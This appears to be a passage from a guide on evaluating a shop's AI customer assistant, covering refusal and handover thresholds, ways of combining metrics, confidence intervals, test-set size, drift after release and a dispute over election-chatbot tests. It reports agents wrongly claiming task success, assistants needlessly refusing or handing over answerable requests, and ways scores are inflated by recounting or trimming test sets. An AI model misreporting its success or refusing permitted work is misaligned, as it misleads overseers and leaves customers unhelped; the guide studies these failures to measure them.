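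One reason is that a passage on a related subject can look like evidence. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature in the game, after one search. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and treated the two as the same. The shop's assistant could make a similar mistake if a longer search for a partner seller's returns policy found the shop's own policy.

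Some retrieval was still much better than none in this test, since models without documents acknowledged the gap only 17.1% of the time. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, where access to search raised accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. The types of question probably explain the difference. Many of the questions in their study were ambiguous, rested on a false premise or had no known answer, so a search was more likely to find distractions than to reveal the problem.

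A team can save time and money by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions. Consistency rises because customers who word a question differently get the same reply, but that reply may be wrong. For example, a customer returning faulty headphones might get the stored answer about returning headphones that work. *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about 10% of reused answers didn't fit the question when the similarity threshold was loose.

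Tightening the similarity threshold reduces how often stored answers are reused, and the right level depends on the traffic. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested a fixed threshold of 0.97 on five streams of queries, each with three limits on wrong answers. The fixed threshold stayed within the limit in 9 of the 15 tests, but in the worst case it produced ten times the permitted errors. On web searches, raising it to 0.99 cut the share of queries that got a stored answer from 23% to 9%. Their method sends some reusable queries to the model to check whether the stored answer would have been right, and it stayed within the limit in all 15 tests.

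A good clarifying question can prevent a wrong action, but asking more often doesn't help by itself. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to ask for clarification either did so for every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions far more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. This comparison covers only two models, so other differences in ability could explain the result.

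*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by adding a small question-asking model to an agent on τ-bench tasks with vague instructions. Before training, the added model asked about four questions per task, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After being trained to ask only informative questions, it asked 1.3 per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. The gain is small for a test of 165 tasks, but conversations were also shorter with the trained model than with the untrained one.

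Using a second model to check results can stop bad ones from getting through, but it also rejects some good ones. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a checker reviewed 229 finished retail tasks and rejected 83 of the 137 failures and 16 of the 92 successes. The share of tasks where the agent wrongly reported success and nothing stopped it fell from 57% to 21%, but the share that were both correct and accepted also fell, from 40% to 33%. The checker can raise completion only if the agent tries again after a rejection or a person finishes the job.

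*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the cost-based answer threshold to handovers. If the right threshold is 90%, an assistant that overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points will act instead of handing over when its actual chance is 85%.

Handover can also improve one metric while worsening another. In the Taobao experiment that Wang and colleagues studied, customers gave lower ratings when a supervisor chose to step in, but they were 3.2 percentage points less likely to return with the same problem. The statistical evidence for the drop in repeat contacts is weak.

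### Three ways to combine the metrics

The shop needs a rule for combining its metrics to choose between the low, middle and high settings. If it requires a setting to meet every target, it must reject all three. This rule protects customers when each target marks a real minimum, but it doesn't show how close each setting came. The middle setting misses the completion target by less than three points and the false acceptance limit by just over three. Counting the targets met would favour the high setting, which meets one while the others meet none, even though it turns away 225 customers it should help.

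A weighted sum takes the size of each miss into account. Suppose the shop multiplies the completion rate by 0.7 and the share of correct refusals by 0.3:

low: 0.7 × 88.2 + 0.3 × 80 = 85.7

middle: 0.7 × 87.4 + 0.3 × 92 = 88.8

high: 0.7 × 73.5 + 0.3 × 97 = 80.6

The middle setting scores highest, and would with any weight on completion from 0.27 to 0.93. But a weighted sum can give very different systems almost the same score. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* uses the same weights, and its default instructions scored 77.6, while the version that reduced correct answers to 74.8% scored 77.3. The paper states that no weights suit every system and that users should choose their own.

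The weights can also be misleading because the two rates have different denominators. One more completed task raises the completion rate by 1/900, while one more correct refusal raises the correct-refusal rate by 1/100. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 appear to favour completion, but they make each correct refusal count almost four times as much as a completed task. The sum also counts a wrong answer within the remit the same as a needless refusal, since both are uncompleted tasks. The expected-cost formula avoids these problems if it includes a term for wrong answers.

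The third method is to maximise one metric while keeping the others within limits. In one example, Thakur and colleagues require a system to attempt at least 95% of answerable questions. The best rate of correct refusals under that requirement was 21.0% without retrieved documents and 83.3% with them, though the two figures come from different models.

The shop could choose the setting with the highest completion rate among those with false acceptances under 5%, which is the high setting. A 10% limit would select the middle setting, and a 20% limit would select the low one, adding 7 completed tasks and 59 bad answers. This method ignores how far a setting falls below the limit, so the shop should check the results at nearby limits before choosing one. It should also limit total bad answers, because 41 of the 49 at the middle setting are wrong answers within the remit, which the false acceptance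 rate doesn't cover.

### When no setting meets every target

Thresholds between the three the shop tested would not reach 90% completion, which requires 810 right answers, because even the low setting produces only 794. A higher threshold can withhold wrong answers without correcting them. To meet both targets at the middle setting, the assistant needs 23 more right answers and 4 fewer false acceptances. The shop should read the 41 wrong answers, the 72 needless refusals and the 8 false acceptances to see whether a missing document or a faulty tool explains enough of them.

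The shop could also narrow the assistant's remit. Suppose 250 of the 900 requests are about warranties, and the high setting completes only 70 of them. If the shop sends all warranty questions straight to staff, the assistant completes about 592 of the remaining 650 requests, or 91%. This meets both targets as long as the false acceptance rate stays at 3%. But the assistant helps 70 fewer customers, so the shop should report both the higher completion rate and how much work it has moved to staff.

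If these steps aren't enough, the shop can delay the release or have staff approve the riskiest replies. It can also relax a target that isn't a hard gate, if the costs justify the change.

### Counting refusals and handovers as completions

A team can also raise its completion rate by changing what it counts. Suppose the shop's assistant hands over every request it declines. The same behaviour produces these scores:

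| What counts as completed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 900 | 88.2% | 87.4% | 73.5% |
| Right answers and correct refusals, out of 1,000 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 75.9% |
| Right answers and handovers within the remit, out of 900 | 90.2% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

Once handovers count, all three settings pass the 90% target and the high setting goes from worst to best. An assistant that handed over everything would score 100%.

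Counting correct refusals makes less difference here because only a tenth of the requests call for one. If the share were 30%, the high setting's combined score would rise from 75.9% to 80.6%, even though the assistant would be no better at either job. An agent that does nothing can also earn credit for refusals. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) also counts both correct answers and correct refusals as accurate. In one of its tests, all 100 questions call for a refusal, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

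Commercial figures can combine different results too. The paid outcomes Sher lists for Fin include resolutions, planned handovers and turning away sales prospects who don't meet the business's criteria. A business that sets up more planned handovers could therefore increase its outcome count even if Fin's answers don't improve.

Some handovers deserve credit, such as the refund split over two cards, which the shop has decided to leave to staff. The shop should list these cases before the test and report them separately from completed tasks. For the middle setting, it could write: "Of 900 requests within its remit, the assistant completed 787, handed over 72 that it should have answered, and got 41 wrong. It correctly declined 92 of the 100 requests outside its remit."

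## What a test set can show about a target

The shop tested the middle setting on 1,000 requests, and a different 1,000 would have given slightly different scores. The assistant completed 787 of 900 tasks, which puts its true completion rate (the rate over all the requests it could receive) between about 85% and 89%. This is strong evidence that it misses the 90% target. The 8 false acceptances out of 100 are much weaker evidence that it misses the 5% limit, because the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

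### Ninety passes in a hundred

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If the shop repeated the test many times with new random requests and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a score p on n cases, the ends of the Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a score of 90%, the formula gives:

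| Passes | Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 | 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A simpler and more common method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Anthropic recommended it in earlier advice on reporting scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails when the pass rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If an assistant passes 30 cases out of 30, both ends of the interval are 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small test sets. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust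 the Results*, also warns against estimating uncertainty by resampling the results, known as bootstrapping, with fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

Whether 90 passes in 100 meet a 90% target depends on whether the target applies to the score or to the assistant's true pass rate. If only the score has to reach 90%, an assistant with a true rate of 85% will pass about 10% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% will fail about 18% of the time. If the shop wants 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, it needs 96 passes. This protects customers better, but an assistant with a true rate of 95% would reach 96 only 44% of the time. With 200 cases, the shop needs 188 passes, and the same assistant has about an 80% chance of reaching that number.

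All of this covers only the luck of which cases are in the test. Mistakes by a model judge add further error.

### Showing that false acceptance is under 5%

If an assistant's true false acceptance rate is 5%, its chance of declining n requests in a row correctly is 0.95ⁿ. This chance first drops below 5% at 59 requests, so 59 cases without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 5%. Each failure raises the number needed:

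| False acceptances | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 8 | 286 |

The shop has to fix the number of cases in advance. If it plans 59 but extends the test to 93 whenever it sees one failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 7.5% probability of passing, up from just under 5%.

In the shop that should decline only 2% of its requests, staff would have to read about 2,950 random conversations to find 59 requests that should be declined. Writing such requests themselves is quicker, but then the result applies only to requests like the ones they wrote.

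The Chinese standard's limit of 15 wrong answers on 300 questions is a pass mark of this weaker kind. A model that scores exactly 15 could have a true error rate from 3% to 8%. To show that the true rate is under 5%, the test can contain at most 8 false acceptances in 300, since even 9, a rate of 3%, is slightly too many.

### Why 20 runs of 50 tasks are not 1,000 cases

Running each task several times looks like a cheap way to get more cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why it isn't. With M tasks and N runs of each, the uncertainty in the average score has two parts:

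variance of the score = (variance between tasks ÷ M) + (average variance between runs of a task ÷ (M × N))

More runs reduce only the second part, because the first depends on which tasks happen to be in the test set and can be reduced only by adding tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times. The success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent cases gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. A team using the first figure would report a margin of error of about five points either way instead of about 14.

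How much the shop gains from repeated runs depends on how its assistant fails. Suppose it runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and the score is 90%. Erratic, the assistant with a 90% chance on every task, has no variance between tasks, so its 1,000 runs really are worth 1,000 cases. Steady always gets the same result on the same task, so its 1,000 runs are worth only 50. If half of an assistant's total variance lies between tasks, the number of independent cases is

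1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

A shop that can do 1,000 runs will therefore usually learn more about the assistant's completion rate from 1,000 different requests than from repeating the same 50 tasks. It still needs repeated runs to measure pass^k. Repeated runs are enough if the shop cares only about those 50 tasks, for example because they are the only refunds the assistant may issue.

Running each task only once can also be misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so an apparent gain of two or three points may be noise.

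Different cases can also be too closely related to count separately. Basedash, a software company, found that several questions in its test set relied on the same table of revenue figures, so a model that misread the table failed four at once. The shop would have the same problem if ten of its questions depended on one paragraph of the returns policy. Anthropic had earlier advised calculating standard errors by group in such cases, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these were also unreliable when there was little data.

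### Several gates and several kinds of task

Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent. Its chance of passing all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%

If an application has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has about a 66% chance of passing all four. To have a 90% chance of passing all four, it would need a 97.4% chance on each. Real tests are rarely independent. With a 90% chance on each test, the overall chance could be as high as 90% if one weakness causes the failures on all four, or as low as 60% if doing well on one test makes another harder.

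Extra gates also stop more bad assistants. An assistant with a 30% chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four less than 1% of the time. The shop should therefore keep the gates it needs, but make each test large enough that a good assistant is very likely to pass.

Separate targets for orders, returns and deliveries are also gates, and they are useful because an average can hide a weak group. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports a test in which chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 14% of voting questions in English but 32% of the same questions in Spanish. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each subtask needs its own interval, because the size of the whole test set is a poor guide to the precision of the results for its parts. In 300 random requests to the shop,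 only about 30 would concern returns, and 27 passes out of 30 could mean a true pass rate of 74%.

The number of cases for each task type depends on what the shop wants to know:

| Aim, for each task type | Cases of that type |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 90% to within about six points | 100 |
| Estimate it to within about three points | 400 |
| Show that it is above 90%, with no failures | 29 |
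| Show that it is above 90%, with two failures | 61 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing this if the true rate is 95% | about 200 |

With 200 cases of each type, an assistant with a true rate of 95% on all three would pass each gate about 80% of the time and all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Raising the chance of passing all three to 80% takes nearly 300 cases of each type. The shop should pick equal numbers of each type, since a random sample of 900 requests would include only about 90 returns. It can then weight each type's rate by its share of traffic to get an overall figure.

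### What 30 cases can show

Commey's January 2026 study, in which Qwen 2.5 fell from 26 passes to 9 after general rules went into its prompt, is a good example of what a small test can do. Commey ran the same 30 questions about supplied documents on a second small model, Llama 3, and also tried guidance worded to avoid any conflict with the task's own rules. The results, with Wilson intervals, were:

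| Prompt | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 (70% to 95%) | 19 (46% to 78%) |
| General rules added | 9 (17% to 48%) | 22 (56% to 86%) |
| Non-conflicting guidance added | 21 (52% to 83%) | 16 (36% to 70%) |

Qwen's intervals for the original prompt and the general rules are far apart, so the rules almost certainly hurt its performance. The other changes are too small to interpret. Llama 3, for example, may have improved because of the general rules or by chance. The 26 passes also can't show whether Qwen met a 90% target in the first place.

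The 30 cases provide somewhat less evidence than 30 independent cases would, because Commey wrote 15 by hand and generated the rest from templates. Each case ran only once, and the checks looked for citation markers and expected words, so some of the answers that stopped passing may have been correct but lacked a citation. The study shows that a harmless-looking edit can break an application, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

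Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a test set that a team runs after every change, but estimates that detecting a five-point difference takes 400 to 600 cases per version. The smaller sets can therefore detect only large regressions. If the old version's pass rate is 90%, 100 separate cases for each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, and 200 give the same chance of detecting a fall to 80%. The estimate of 400 to 600 is too low for assistants with pass rates near 50%, since telling 50% from 55% takes nearly 1,600 cases per version.

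The shop can use fewer test cases if it runs both versions on the same ones and compares the results pair by pair. As Arawjo points out, this cancels the noise that the two versions share, such as the effect of a question that is hard for both.

### How a met target stops holding

A test result describes one version of an application and one mix of requests, and both can change after release.

A change in traffic can push an application below its target even if the application itself stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a one-week sample were about elections or voting. On Election Day, the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A weakness on voting questions would have affected about ten times the share of conversations that day. The shop can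 expect a similar rise in returns requests after Christmas. If its assistant completes 70% of returns requests and 96% of the rest, its overall rate is 93% when returns make up a tenth of requests, but falls to 86%, below the target, when they make up four-tenths.

Commey notes that providers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version. Epoch AI, a research group, found that bugs and instability at the companies providing access to models were the largest source of error in its benchmark results, especially for newer models.

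An update can also make an application better. The States United Democracy Center studied nearly 1,000 chatbot answers about elections from autumn 2025 and winter 2026. CyberScoop reports that both models' error rates had fallen to zero in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan by the 2026 tests. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, a serious fault that repeating only the accuracy test would not have revealed.

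A team may change a prompt to fix one complaint and test only that complaint. The edit may do harm elsewhere, as with Commey's general rules.

Changing the test set can raise the score without improving the assistant. Suppose the assistant passes 86 of 100 cases. If the shop drops five of the failures as unrealistic, the score becomes 86 out of 95, or 90.5%. If it instead adds 40 easy cases and the assistant passes them all, the score becomes 126 out of 140, or 90%. Both changes might be defensible, since some cases are faulty and some test sets are too hard. The shop should record the reason for each change and rescore the previous version of the assistant on the new set. If that version's score also rises, the test has become easier.

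Developers can tune an assistant to the test without intending to cheat. For example, an engineer sees that the assistant gave the wrong answer about opened headphones and adds a sentence about headphones to its instructions. The case now passes, but a customer who has opened an electric toothbrush still gets the wrong answer.

Trying many versions has a similar effect. An assistant with a true rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 90 out of 100. If the shop tries five equally good versions and their results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will reach the target. The shop would release that version even though it is no better than the others.

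### Testing the version that users meet

A dispute over the 2026 US midterm elections shows how much test results can depend on which version a tester uses. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions copied verbatim from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

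NPR covered the results on 2 November, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of that story, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface and the website and found them similar.

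The objection is reasonable in principle, because a developer interface gives access to a model without all the instructions, search tools and filters that surround it on a consumer website. For questions about deadlines, access to current information could decide whether an answer is right. In Anthropic's own tests on more than 600 election prompts, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. The prompts were three variations each of about 200 questions, so they amount to fewer than 600 independent cases. An assistant can also search and still give the wrong deadline, so these figures don't measure how often the answers were right.

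The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of evidence for settling the dispute, but it was an internal check. Until the paired answers are public, the figure of one in three is a serious warning about Claude rather than a reliable estimate of what visitors to the website saw. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), an opinion article about an earlier election test, had already acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

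The products were also changing during the test. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now drew on voting information compiled with state and local election officials. Answers from early and late October may therefore have come from different versions of the application. Anthropic told NPR that it had also recently changed Claude's instructions on its website for handling requests for voting advice.

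The shop can avoid this argument by sending its test requests through the chat window that customers use, with test accounts and test orders. If that is too slow for the full set, it can run most cases through the developer interface and send a random 100 through both. It should then read every pair of answers that differ. Each reported result should include the date and the versions of the model, instructions and documents.

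### Hidden tests, fresh cases and rollbacks

Defenders of fixed targets can accept all this and reply that the targets need better upkeep. A car can also pass inspection and still fail a month later, and the usual remedy is another inspection. They would add four safeguards to the target.

A hidden test set is a strong defence against tuning, because developers can't write instructions for cases they haven't seen. Somebody outside the development team keeps a few hundred cases, runs them before each release, and tells the developers only whether the assistant passed. The defence weakens with use, because a team that submits twenty versions and keeps the one that passes is still selecting for luck. The answers also go out of date, so the set's owner has to check them whenever a policy they depend on changes, such as the returns policy.

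To keep up with changes in what customers ask, the shop could draw 100 recent conversations at random each month and have staff grade them. The scores will be noisy, though. If the assistant's true rate stays at 92%, the second of two such samples will score at least four points below the first about 18% of the time. Under QAwerk's rule of rejecting a drop of more than three points, the shop would then block an assistant that hadn't changed. The shop should use recent conversations to estimate the current rate, and the same fixed cases to compare versions.

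Daily reruns of the fixed set can reveal an unannounced model update within a day, but they also produce false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of failing an unchanged assistant, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Requiring a second failure on a different set of cases before raising the alarm reduces the chance to about 7%, though it also makes small but real declines harder to catch.

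The last safeguard is a rollback rule, which the shop should write before it needs one. The rule could be to restore the previous instructions after two failed runs, and to switch off refunds as soon as one goes to the wrong customer, since nobody should wait for statistical confidence about a hard gate. Old instructions are easy to restore, but an old model may be impossible to restore if the supplier has withdrawn it, so the shop also needs the option of sending requests to staff. A rollback doesn't help customers who have already acted on a wrong answer, and it doesn't address a change in what customers ask.

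These safeguards make a target much harder to pass by luck or by gaming it, and they help staff notice faults sooner. They also take far more work than the one-page scorecard that made fixed targets attractive. Grading 100 conversations a month at five minutes each takes more than eight hours of staff time.
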